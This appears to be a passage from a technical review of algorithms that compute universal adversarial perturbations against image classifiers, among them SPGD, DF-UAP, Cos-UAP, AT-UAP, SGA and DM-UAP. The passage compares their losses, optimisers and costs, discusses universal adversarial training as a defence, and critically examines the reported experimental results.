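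| First pattern | 0.1, 0.1, 30 | 10.07 | 3.07 |
| Second pattern | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the true label, so the first pattern fools the network on only one image. A loss of 4 corresponds to 1.8%, so the second pattern almost certainly fools it on all three. Yet the first pattern has a much higher average loss. Shafahi and colleagues therefore replace ℓ with min(ℓ, β), and with β = 9 the second pattern has the higher average.

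The cap also changes the gradients. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the network's score for the true label is −(1 − p), whose size is about 0.1 for an image with a loss of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for an image with a loss of 30. Without the cap, other things being equal, an image that v already fools beyond doubt would contribute about ten times as much to the update as one that the network still labels confidently and correctly. With the cap, the loss is flat above β, so the fooled image contributes nothing until its loss drops below β again.

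This cap resembles the iterative DeepFool method's rule of skipping images that v already fools, but it takes effect much later. With a cap of 9, an image keeps influencing v until the probability of its true label falls to about 1 in 8,000, which leaves a margin against later updates that partly reverse the change.

A cap can also be too low. With β = 3, an image stops contributing to the gradient once the true label's probability falls to 5%, which can still be the highest probability among 1,000 labels. Shafahi and colleagues compared caps of 3, 9 and 27 with no cap on Inception-V3. They ran each setting on five random subsets of the training data and measured accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set. The attack was more successful with a cap of 9 than without one.

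That test used one network with 1,000 categories, and the best cap may well depend on the number of categories. A network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 6.9 with 1,000 categories and 2.3 with ten. Later work has still tended to keep the cap of 9. The 2023 paper on gradient aggregation reuses it, along with the step size of 1 (written as 1/255), for its SPGD baseline.

A targeted attack avoids the problem. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) computes its patterns with mini-batch gradient steps that lower the cross-entropy for a chosen target label. That loss cannot fall below zero, so no single success can dominate the average. The paper uses this algorithm because it is simple and the paper's questions do not depend on the highest possible success rate.

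Even when capped, cross-entropy is not the best loss for this purpose. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) also uses mini-batches, and reports lower fooling ratios with cross-entropy than with a loss that involves fewer of the network's scores.

### Which optimiser

Shafahi and colleagues compared the sign step with three other ways to use the gradient g, testing them on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The network was a Wide ResNet with a clean accuracy of 95.2%. They used 5,000 training images, batches of 128, a budget of 8 and a step size of 1.

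| Optimiser | What it adds to v | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | The gradient, times the step size | 42.56% |
| SGD with momentum | A decaying sum of past gradients | 13.08% |
| Adam | A running average of gradients, rescaled for each entry | 13.30% |
| Sign step | The sign of each entry, times the step size | 13.79% |

Random guessing among ten labels would be right 10% of the time, so the last three patterns leave the network little better than chance. The differences between these three are too small to rank them. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, before counting variation between runs.

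Plain SGD probably does badly because its steps are too short. If an entry of g is 0.01, a step size of 1 moves that pixel value by 0.01, and reaching the budget would take 800 updates in the same direction. The sign step needs only eight. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the advantage of Adam and the sign step to their "normalized" gradients, which make them converge faster and depend less on the step size. But momentum does not normalize anything, and it did just as well in the end, so plain SGD might also have done well with a larger step size. The main advantage of the sign step is that the user can choose α from the budget alone, without knowing how large the gradients are. The sign step became the default for the ImageNet experiments.

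The drawback is that a pixel with a tiny, noisy gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient, which matters most with small batches. The optimisers also produce perturbations with visibly different textures.

### How many images

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of training images on Inception-V3 and found that the attack became much stronger above 1,000 images, the number of categories. More computation cannot explain the improvement, because the attack used 50,000 image gradients in 100 passes over 500 images but only 40,000 in ten passes over 4,000 images.

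The larger sets supplied more varied images. With only 500 images, at least half the categories have no example, and v can fit the peculiarities of those images. It is less clear whether the number of categories sets the threshold, because all the sets came from ImageNet and the experiment can't distinguish the effect of missing categories from that of having too few images.

### The timing experiment

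The table gives the full results of the comparison with the iterative DeepFool method, in which both algorithms made ten passes over 5,000 images with an l-infinity budget of 10. Shafahi and colleagues ran the older algorithm themselves, using its authors' code and suggested parameters, partly because the original paper had not reported accuracy under attack.

| | InceptionV1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
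| Clean accuracy, training images | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Clean accuracy, validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Iterative DeepFool method, training images | 43.5% | 39.5% |
| Iterative DeepFool method, validation images | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| SPGD, training images | 17.2% | 23.1% |
| SPGD, validation images | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Iterative DeepFool method, time | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| SPGD, time | 482 s | 953 s |

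The claimed 13-fold speed-up is the mean of the two time ratios, 20.4 and 6.4. Adding the seconds for both networks before dividing gives 11.1. Neither figure is much use for predicting the speed-up on a third network, since the two ratios differ by a factor of three.

The times per image help explain this difference. Ten passes over 5,000 images make 50,000 visits. SPGD took about 10 milliseconds per visit on InceptionV1 and 19 on VGG16, while the iterative method took 197 and 122. A gradient evidently takes longer to compute on VGG16, yet the iterative method ran faster there. Its pattern fooled VGG16 more thoroughly than InceptionV1, so the loop could probably skip more images.

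Because the experiment held the number of passes equal, and not success, the ratios probably understate SPGD's advantage in these particular runs.

On the other hand, Shafahi and colleagues studied the best cap for their own method on ImageNet but did not tune the older one, which may have contributed to its weak rerun on VGG16. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, provide outside evidence that the original algorithm is slow, though not for any particular speed ratio. They needed more than 40 minutes to compute one pattern with an open-source version on an RTX 4090, a far newer graphics card than those in the early papers.

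SPGD also produced the stronger pattern on smaller images, again with 5,000 training images and ten passes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, it reduced accuracy to 13.9%, compared with 20.0% for the iterative method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reduced accuracy to 5.7%, compared with 24.87%, using a budget of 76.5, which makes the pattern very visible. Shafahi and colleagues report only SPGD results for two other ImageNet networks. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 16.4% on ResNet-152 and from 78% to 20.1% on Inception-V3.

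### Training a network against a moving pattern

Cheap patterns made a new defence affordable. Retraining VGG-F on precomputed patterns had given it little protection against fresh ones. Adversarial training instead computes new perturbations as the weights change. In the universal version, the weights w and the pattern v pull the same loss in opposite directions:

min over w, max over ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, of (1/N) Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ + v).

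Earlier attempts ran an inner loop to compute a universal perturbation after each update of the weights. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one perturbation v throughout training and refine it a little with each batch. Their algorithm first updates the weights w to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, then moves v by one sign step to raise the loss, and then projects v back to within the perturbation budget. The sign step is as large as the budget, so with a budget of 8, an entry of v can go from 8 to 0 in one update and to −8 in the next. Each batch needs two backward passes, one for w and one for v, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training.

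The second algorithm removes one of these passes. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation, so a single pass is enough to update both w and v. The update to v then uses the weights as they were before their own update. Shafahi and colleagues expected this slight delay to matter little, because v should work on almost any image and carries over from batch to batch.

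They trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 90 epochs with each algorithm, using a budget of 10, and then computed new universal perturbations against the finished networks.

| Training of AlexNet | Approximate cost | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Alternating updates | 2 | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Simultaneous updates | 1 | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On ImageNet, the alternating algorithm preserved most of the network's accuracy under attack but lowered its clean accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. The simultaneous version lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points and gave much less protection, so the delay matters on this dataset. It mattered less on CIFAR-10, where both versions reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.5%, and accuracy under attack was 91.8% with alternating updates and 86.1% with simultaneous ones. For ResNet-101, a larger ImageNet network,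 Shafahi and colleagues report that universal adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 7.23% to 74.43%.

Training against single-image attacks also protects against universal perturbations, because a network that withstands a pattern tailored to each image should withstand a shared one of the same size. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a seven-step attack on every image kept 86.1% accuracy under universal attack. But this training required about four times as much computation as the alternating algorithm and reduced clean accuracy to 87.25%. Shafahi and colleagues consider such training impossible for ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 10.

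Universal adversarial training gives much weaker protection against attacks on individual images. Under a 20-step single-image attack, the universally trained CIFAR-10 network was 17.2% accurate, compared with 45.8% for the network trained on single-image attacks and 0% for an ordinary one. Single-image attacks computed on the universally trained network also transferred unusually well, reducing the average accuracy of other networks to 35.4%, compared with 74.9% for attacks computed on the ordinary network. An attacker could therefore use the defence to build a better surrogate.

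Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, reimplemented universal adversarial training because Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a different attack algorithm, again with a budget of 8. Accuracy under attack was 88.5% for a ResNet-18 and 89.8% for a Wide ResNet, a little below the original 91.8%. The defence therefore held up reasonably well in this reimplementation, although the networks and the attack were not identical.

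Benz and colleagues also improved the method by keeping a separate pattern for each category during training, because a single pattern doesn't harm all categories equally. On an ordinary ResNet-18, for example, one pattern lowered the accuracy of every CIFAR-10 category except "bird". The defender can use separate patterns because the training images have labels, but an attacker would have to know the category of each new image in advance. The change raised accuracy under attack to 93.0% for the ResNet-18 and 94.8% for the Wide ResNet. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 81.3% to 90.4% for a wide 50-layer network, although clean accuracy was still 6.6 points below that of the ordinary network.

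*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the slower approach of computing strong perturbations during training. It reports high robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, and extends the method to segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. Benz and colleagues estimate that the method is about 20 times slower than normal training. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later method that trains with category-specific masks and runs the two halves of the min-max problem in parallel, with reported savings in computation on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

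A defender who receives a finished network may prefer to repair it instead of retraining it. Sun and colleagues do this without computing any universal perturbations. They observed that a universal perturbation concentrates activity in a network's deep layers on fewer units. Their method alters clean images to produce the same concentration, then fine-tunes the network to label the altered images correctly. It uses at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average. Across seven networks, it raised accuracy under targeted universal attack from 12.6% to 69.3% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points.

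Fine-tuning on untargeted single-image attacks with the same number of clean images reached only 29.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points, averaged over six networks. Short fine-tuning on a small sample is much weaker than training on all the data from the start, so this result does not necessarily contradict the success of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on ten precomputed patterns, which reached 47.6% with no loss of clean accuracy. Neither test includes a pattern that changes along with the weights, so neither shows how universal adversarial training would have compared.

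## Other loss functions and altered training images

Even when cross-entropy is capped, images that the network still labels correctly with high confidence barely affect the update, although they are the furthest from being misclassified. Two methods keep the mini-batch loop but replace this loss. A third also changes the training images.

### DF-UAP: a loss on two scores

A classifier's last layer computes one score per label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues take their loss directly from the logits. Let z_c be the logit of the true label for the perturbed image, and zᵢ the logits of the other labels. The method, which result tables list as DF-UAP, minimises

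max(z_c − max zᵢ, −κ), with the inner maximum over all i ≠ c.

The first term is the true label's logit minus the largest wrong label's logit. If the logits are (8, 5, 1) and the first label is true, the loss is 3. Lowering the first logit or raising the second by 1 reduces the loss by 1, however confident the network is, while small changes to the third have no effect. Once a wrong label's logit exceeds the true label's by κ, the image no longer affects the update, much as under Shafahi and colleagues' cap. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, chose κ = 10 after comparing values up to 50. DF-UAP updates v with Adam and rescales it to the budget instead of clipping it.

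Their ablation covers only targeted attacks, with "sea lion" as the target. It compares four losses: cross-entropy, a loss that only raises the target's logit, and two capped losses based on the target's lead over the strongest other label. One capped loss changes both logits, while the other treats the competing logit as fixed and changes only the target's. The table averages the results over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with five runs on each.

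| Loss | Images that changed label | Images relabelled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Target logit, no cap | 84.5% | 65.0% |
| Capped lead, both logits change | 84.1% | 68.5% |
| Capped lead, only the target's logit changes | 86.2% | 66.7% |

Zhang and colleagues prefer the last loss, which changed the most labels, but the third more often produced the target label. On AlexNet, even cross-entropy did so more often than the preferred loss (55.4% against 49.4%). Results for a single target label are also weak evidence, because success on AlexNet ranged from 30.1% to 72.3% across eight target labels.

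Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) provide a better test of the loss for untargeted attacks in *CD-UAP*. They designed an attack on selected categories and also tried it on all categories at once. They compared cross-entropy with a bounded logit loss, which is the DF-UAP loss with κ = 0. With a budget of 10, replacing cross-entropy with the bounded loss raised the fooling ratio from 93.5% to 94.2% on VGG-19, from 86.8% to 90.2% on ResNet-152, and from 83.1% to 85.9% on Inception-V3. On VGG-19, the attack achieved nearly all of its improvement over the iterative DeepFool method with cross-entropy alone, while on ResNet-152 the bounded loss accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement.

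Zhang and colleagues report no training time for DF-UAP. Their targeted runs used 1,000 updates with batches of 32. That makes 32,000 image gradients, fewer than the 50,000 in Shafahi and colleagues' timing experiment.

### Does the perturbation dominate the image?

The DF-UAP paper proposes that a universal perturbation works because it contains a feature that the network recognises even without the photograph, which behaves like noise added to that feature.

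To measure this, Zhang and colleagues gave the network the image alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum, and recorded all 1,000 logits for each. They computed the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part. This is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. The part with the higher correlation counts as dominant. As a check, they summed 1,000 pairs of ordinary images. VGG-19 gave 445 of the sums the same label as one of the two images, and in 96% of these cases that image had the higher correlation.

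The supplement gives these results for a photograph of a lorikeet on VGG-19.

| Added to the photograph | Correlation with the photograph's logits | Correlation with the added pattern's logits | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | Lorikeet |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 | 0.95 | Sea lion |
| Single-image, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | Macaw |
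| Single-image, targeted | 0.62 | 0.25 | Sea lion |

Other photographs may give less extreme values. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022), Li, Yang and colleagues averaged the correlation with the pattern over 50,000 images. For patterns computed on clean images, the averages ranged from 0.55 on GoogLeNet to 0.74 on VGG-16.

The targeted result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one extreme logit can produce a high correlation on its own. If two unrelated lists of 1,000 numbers each have a standard deviation of 1, setting the same entry in both to 100 raises their correlation to about 0.91, although the other 999 entries remain unrelated. A targeted attack raises one logit in this way. The untargeted result of 0.84 is more informative, since that attack did not choose a label in advance. Even so, a correlation between outputs shows which part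 the network's response resembles but does not establish that the other part acts as noise.

Replacing the training photographs tests the claim more directly. If they only serve as noise, unrelated photographs should work just as well, and they nearly do. Averaged over eight targets, patterns for VGG-16 changed 92.5% of labels when computed on ImageNet and 92.1% when computed on Places365, a collection of scenes. But patterns for VGG-19 computed on white images and Gaussian noise changed only 37.0% and 33.5% of labels, respectively, and almost never produced the target. The network labeled the white-image pattern "sea lion" when given the pattern alone, so the feature was present but lost its effect when a photograph was added. Photographs evidently interfere with the pattern in ways that random noise does not.

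Some photographs keep their label when a pattern is added, such as a pineapple in the supplement that resisted both a targeted and an untargeted pattern. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) found in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* that such resistance is systematic. They computed five patterns for VGG-16, each of which failed on between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images. Any two of them failed on more than 1,000 of the same images, but the overlap would be fewer than 40 if the failures were independent. The resistant images tended to contain repetitive patterns of their own. A photograph can therefore be a strong signal too, so the evidence supports calling the added pattern "dominant" better than it supports calling the photograph "noise".

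The dominance account may also explain why most perturbed images receive the same label. One of the 2021 patterns fooled VGG-16 on 97.4% of images and turned 90.1% of all images into "brain coral". Random noise that changed 42.7% of labels produced "brain coral" for only 0.1% of images, which counts against the suggestion by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that such labels occupy large regions of image space. The dominant label also depends on the training images. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack Supplementary Material*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) used only photographs of quilts, and the label became "candle". The labels with the highest logits for the pattern alone closely matched those with the highest average logits for perturbed images.

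*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* tests whether the dominant signal is a feature of the target category. The researchers added targeted perturbations to images, relabelled each image with its target, and trained new networks on the result, so that only the perturbations connected the images with their labels. Networks trained on single-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while those trained on universal ones reached 23.2%. Guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. Universal perturbations therefore contain some information that helps a network recognise real members of a category, but much less than single-image perturbations do. This is surprising, because people can make out birds and dogs' heads in the universal ones.

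### Cos-UAP: turning the output away from its original direction

The 2021 paper also introduced a loss that needs no labels. Let z be the logits for the clean image and z′ those for the perturbed one. Cos-UAP minimises their cosine similarity,

cos(z, z′) = z·z′ / (‖z‖‖z′‖),

averaged over the batch. Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives a clean image the logits (4, −1, −3), so that it chooses label 1. The table compares several possible outputs after perturbation. An attack using cross-entropy tries to make it large, while Cos-UAP tries to make the cosine small.

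| Logits after perturbation | Label | Cross-entropy for label 1 | Cosine with clean logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −1, −3) | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| (1, 2, −3) | 2 | 1.32 | 0.58 |
| (5, 10, −15) | 2 | 5.01 | 0.58 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2.41 | −0.97 |

The fourth output is five times the third. Its cross-entropy is almost four times as high, but its cosine is the same, so making an existing mistake more confident does not improve the cosine loss. The last output, where the order of the labels has reversed, scores best under this loss. The loss needs no cap because the cosine always lies between −1 and 1.

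One drawback is that the second output has a lower cosine than the third, even though its image has kept its label. The cosine also changes when the same constant is added to every logit, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. For example, subtracting 2 from each logit in the second row raises the cosine from 0.19 to 0.78.

The published pseudocode starts v at zero, where the cosine is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is therefore zero, so in exact arithmetic v would never change. Starting from a small random pattern avoids this problem. In practice, rounding errors, which Adam magnifies, may also be enough to move v away from zero.

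As a control, Zhang and colleagues tried to produce dominance directly by maximising the cosine similarity between the logits of the pattern alone and those of the perturbed image. This lowered the fooling ratio from 97.4% to 94.6% on VGG-16 and from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152, but made almost no difference on GoogLeNet (90.5% and 90.7%). Combining the two losses also worked less well than using the original loss alone. Dominance therefore seems to be a by-product of successful attacks, and maximising it seems to be a poor way to create them.

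The control doesn't show whether the cosine loss is better than cross-entropy or the DF-UAP loss. Cos-UAP improved on DF-UAP's 94.3% for VGG-16, but it also clips v instead of rescaling it, which lets more pixels reach the limit. Weng and colleagues compared losses more fairly by testing them within the same training frameworks. The cosine loss had the highest overall fooling ratio for untargeted attacks, while losses based on the difference between two logits did consistently well for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The choice of layer may also matter. *FG-UAP* (2022) attacks layers where a network's responses to images of the same category have become nearly identical, and reports 95.6% on ResNet-152.

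Cos-UAP is also fast. Zhang and colleagues report that 1,000 updates take about one minute on a single graphics card, compared with several hours for the iterative DeepFool method.

### AT-UAP: training images that resist

Li and colleagues make the training images harder to fool before each update of v. Their method, AT-UAP, solves

max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε₁ of the average of [min over ‖x* − x‖₂ ≤ ε₂ of ℓ(x* + v, y)],

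where y is the true label and ℓ is minus its logit. The inner minimum moves each image x, within a small Euclidean radius, to the point x* where the network favours the true label most. The outer maximum then looks for a pattern that lowers the true label's logit even there. Li and colleagues reason that a pattern which depends on fragile details of the training images will fail this test, so the training should favour more robust patterns.

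For each batch, the algorithm takes ten inner steps of length ε₂/10, using the gradient with momentum, and then makes one Adam update to v. With a batch of 32, this requires 320 gradients for the images and 32 for v, eleven times as many as the ordinary loop. Over 1,000 updates, the total is 352,000 gradients instead of 32,000. Li and colleagues report using a TITAN Xp graphics card but give no training time.

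The published inner step computes its gradient at x* without adding v, so it only approximates the max-min problem. It makes the network more confident about the image alone, whatever the current pattern v is. This suggests that an implementation could save computation by computing x* once for each image and reusing it.

The radius ε₂ is also puzzling. Li and colleagues set it to 4 for real photographs and describe pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale, where 4 is only about 3% of the average DeepFool step for CaffeNet and seems too small to matter. If the radius is instead measured on a 0 to 1 scale, it corresponds to 1,020 on the 0 to 255 scale.

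A second component, the consistency regulariser, encourages v to produce similar outputs on different images. It scales each perturbed image's logit vector to length 1, makes these vectors the columns of a matrix A, and lowers log det(AᵀA). For two images whose logit vectors have cosine c, log det(AᵀA) equals log(1 − c²), which is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and −1.66 when c = 0.9. The regulariser has a weight of 0.05 in the total loss.

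Li and colleagues tested the inner steps by replacing them with Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length. The table gives fooling ratios in percent.

| Change to the training images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.26 | 89.13 | 94.49 | 95.35 | 90.46 | 93.14 |
| Inner steps, no regulariser | 96.59 | 90.35 | 96.94 | 97.11 | 90.78 | 94.35 |
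| Inner steps and regulariser | 97.01 | 90.82 | 97.51 | 97.56 | 91.52 | 94.88 |

The inner steps add 1.2 points on average, or 1.7 if the noise runs also used the regulariser. The regulariser adds about half a point. On ResNet-152, its gain of 0.74 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.78 over five runs, so it may be due to chance.

The noise runs used far fewer gradients, but extra updates alone would probably not have made up the difference. Zhang and colleagues found only marginal gains after 1,000 updates in the targeted experiments with DF-UAP. The inner steps therefore seem to help, mainly on the two VGG networks. On AlexNet and ResNet-152, computing eleven times as many gradients improved the result by about a third of a point before the regulariser was added.

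## Aggregated gradients and varying model weights

AT-UAP uses most of its computation on the training images, while stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) uses extra computation to choose each step of the pattern. Liu, Zhong and colleagues introduced SGA in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* as an improvement on SPGD. A later method, DM-UAP, extends AT-UAP's approach from the images to the network's weights.

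### How sign steps cancel

A sign step ignores the size of each gradient entry. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with four pixel values and the gradients from two successive mini-batches:

g₁ = (−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70)

g₂ = (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01).

Two sign steps of size α change the pattern by

α(−1, 1, 1, 1) + α(1, 1, 1, −1) = α(0, 2, 2, 0).

The first and last pixels have by far the largest gradients but end up where they started, because a tiny gradient of the opposite sign in one batch cancels the effect of the large one in the other. The two gradients sum to (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), which is positive everywhere, so one sign step on the sum moves all four pixels by α.

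If the average of the two gradients, (0.495, 0.06, 0.175, 0.345), applies throughout, then to first order the two separate steps together raise the loss by 0.47α, while the single step on the sum raises it by 1.075α, more than twice as much.

Liu and colleagues call this cancellation "gradient vanishing", a term that usually describes gradients shrinking as they pass back through a network's layers. Here the gradients can be large, and the problem comes from reducing them to their signs. It can occur even when the two batches don't conflict. In the example, g₁·g₂ is zero, so the gradients are perpendicular. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes a more severe problem in the iterative DeepFool method, where gradients from different images often point in conflicting directions and make the pattern oscillate.

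In a simple model, small batches leave pixels with noisy gradients well inside the perturbation budget, even after many updates. The model considers one pixel whose gradient is positive on average, but whose average is only one fiftieth of its standard deviation across images. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a batch of 10 images gives the right sign 52.5% of the time and a batch of 250 gives it 62.4% of the time. If the pixel's value moves up or down by 1 at each update, within a budget of 10, its long-run average is about 3.5 with batches of 10 and 8.5 with batches of 250.

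Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments with SPGD. As they increased the batch size, successive gradients pointed in more similar directions, the algorithm used fewer sign operations, and the average fooling ratio over five networks rose. With very large batches, however, the fooling ratio fell.

They explain this fall by analogy with research on training networks, where large batches tend to lead to sharp optima. At a sharp optimum, the loss changes quickly nearby, so a pattern that works well on the training images may do worse on new images or another network. A simpler explanation is that the largest batches may have done worse partly because the algorithm had fewer chances to correct the pattern. A pass over 10,000 images gives 40 updates with batches of 250 but only four with batches of 2,500, and the comparison did not hold the number of updates constant.

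### The inner and outer loops

SGA uses small batches to try out changes on a temporary copy u of the pattern v, and updates v only after adding up the gradients from those batches. It works as follows.

1. Take the next outer batch of 250 images. Set u equal to v and set the running sum G to zero.
2. Draw a small inner batch at random from the outer batch and compute its average gradient g at the current u.
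3. Add g to G. Then replace u with u + α·sign(g) and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until the algorithm has made M inner steps.
5. Discard u, replace v with v + α·sign(G), and clip v to the budget.

Each pass through the outer loop therefore changes a pixel of v by at most α. The temporary pattern u can change much more. With a step size of 1 and a budget of 10, twenty steps can move a pixel from one limit to the other, and SGA takes at least 100 inner steps. G thus combines gradients from many different patterns within the budget.

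Sign cancellation can explain why SPGD does better with batches of 250 than with batches of 10, but it cannot by itself explain why SGA should beat SPGD with batches of 250, because both then take one sign for every 250 images. Drawing the same images several times also adds no new images to the average. SGA differs by taking its gradients along the path of u. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise along this path helps v escape sharp optima. One can also think of G as the gradient of a smoothed loss, averaged over many patterns, which would favour a v that works across a wide region.

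### Counting the work

In the main comparison, SPGD and SGA each made 20 passes over 10,000 training images, updating v 800 times. Liu and colleagues used different inner settings for different networks.

| Method and network | Images per gradient step | Gradient steps per update of v | Image gradients per update | Image gradients in 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD, every network | 250 | 1 | 250 | 200,000 |
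| SGA, AlexNet | 1 | 500 | 500 | 400,000 |
| SGA, GoogLeNet | 2 | 250 | 500 | 400,000 |
| SGA, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 800,000 |

A comparison at equal numbers of updates therefore favours SGA. With the same number of gradients on VGG-16, SPGD could make 3,200 updates instead of 800, or average the gradients over 1,000 images for each update.

Running times may differ by even more than these counts do. A graphics card can process SPGD's 250 images in parallel, whereas SGA must finish each inner step before it can start the next. On AlexNet, SGA computes only twice as many gradients as SPGD, but it does so in 500 consecutive steps on single images.

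Liu and colleagues ran a control on VGG-16 to check whether the extra gradients alone explained the improvement. They kept the inner loop but set v to the final u instead of using the summed gradient. This control uses as many gradients as SGA, but its average fooling ratio over the five networks was clearly lower. Aggregation therefore helps, at least compared with using the same number of gradients for small sign steps.

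But the control is essentially SPGD with batches of 10, a size at which the gradient's signs are noisy. A stronger control would run SPGD with batches of 250 for 80 passes. Liu and colleagues also tuned SGA more closely than SPGD. On VGG-16, they compared inner batches of 2, 5, 10 and 20 images, and 10 worked best. The fooling ratio peaked when the inner loop used each image four times on average. They set SPGD's batch size to 250 to match the number of updates, so a different size might have worked better.

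### Momentum as a cheaper remedy

Momentum can also reduce sign cancellation. Before each sign step, it adds the new gradient to 0.9 times the sum from earlier steps. In the four-pixel example, the second step then uses

0.9g₁ + g₂ = (0.991, 0.11, 0.345, 0.62),

and moves every pixel upwards. The two steps together give α(0, 2, 2, 2), so only the first pixel loses its progress. Momentum requires no additional image gradients, only enough memory to store one extra pattern.

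Liu and colleagues tested both methods with and without momentum, so the two effects can be separated. The table averages their cross-entropy results over five surrogates (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). The transfer column averages the ratios from testing each pattern on the other four networks.

| Method | White-box fooling ratio | Transfer fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 92.8% | 56.1% |
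| SPGD with momentum | 95.2% | 58.6% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| SGA with momentum | 95.9% | 63.9% |

On the surrogate itself, momentum alone gives nearly all the benefit of SGA. SPGD with momentum has a slightly higher white-box average than AT-UAP, which reached 94.9%. An attacker who has the target network's weights and plenty of training images therefore has little reason to compute SGA's extra gradients.

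The evidence for SGA is stronger in transfer attacks than in white-box attacks. SGA without momentum raised the average transfer ratio by 5.9 points, while adding momentum to SPGD raised it by 2.5. SGA outperformed SPGD in all 20 surrogate-target pairs, so the average gain does not come from just a few of them. The larger gain on other networks also fits the idea that the inner path leads to patterns that work over a wider region. However, white-box ratios are close to 100% and leave less room for improvement, which may explain some of the difference.

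SGA also had a large advantage with only 500 training images, averaging 78.6% in the white-box setting against 63.0% for SPGD. On ResNet-152, the figures were 52.1% and 23.4%. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of aggregation. If the batch size and number of passes stayed the same, SPGD made only 40 updates, and a pixel needs at least ten to reach the limit. SPGD may therefore have stopped too early, while SGA's inner loop still computed many gradients for each update.

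### DM-UAP: shifting the weights as well as the images

AT-UAP trains v to work on images that resist it. The 2025 paper on dynamic maximin optimization extends this approach to pairs of images and network weights. Its method, DM-UAP, makes small changes to both that lower the loss, then searches for a perturbation that raises it despite those changes.

Let L(w, x + v) be the average loss on a batch of images x for a network with weights w. The problem then has one maximum and two minimums:

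max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ of the average of [min over ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ ρ of min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of L(w′, x′ + v)].

Here ρ limits the change to the weights and r limits the change to the images. The algorithm processes each mini-batch in three stages.

1. Shift the weights from w to w′, within the radius ρ, to lower the loss.
2. Keep w′ fixed and shift the images from x to x′, within the radius r, to lower the loss further.
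3. Use Adam to update v so that it raises the loss for w′ and x′, keeping v within the budget.

The shifted weights serve only to compute v. The attacker doesn't alter the target network, and later adds the finished pattern to unaltered images.

If both radii measure Euclidean length, and the algorithm makes each shift in one step, the first two stages have a simple form:

w′ = w − ρ·∇L/‖∇L‖, with the gradient taken over the weights,

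x′ = x − r·∇L/‖∇L‖, with the gradient taken over the images at w′.

Several shorter steps can approximate the minimum more closely. For small radii, the loss that v has to raise is then roughly

L − ρ‖gradient over the weights‖ − r‖gradient over the images‖.

DM-UAP therefore favours patterns that produce a high loss without depending on the exact weights or pixel values. Suppose pattern A has a loss of 5 with the original weights, but a small change to the weights lowers it to 1. Pattern B's loss falls only from 4 to 3. SPGD would choose A, while DM-UAP would choose B.

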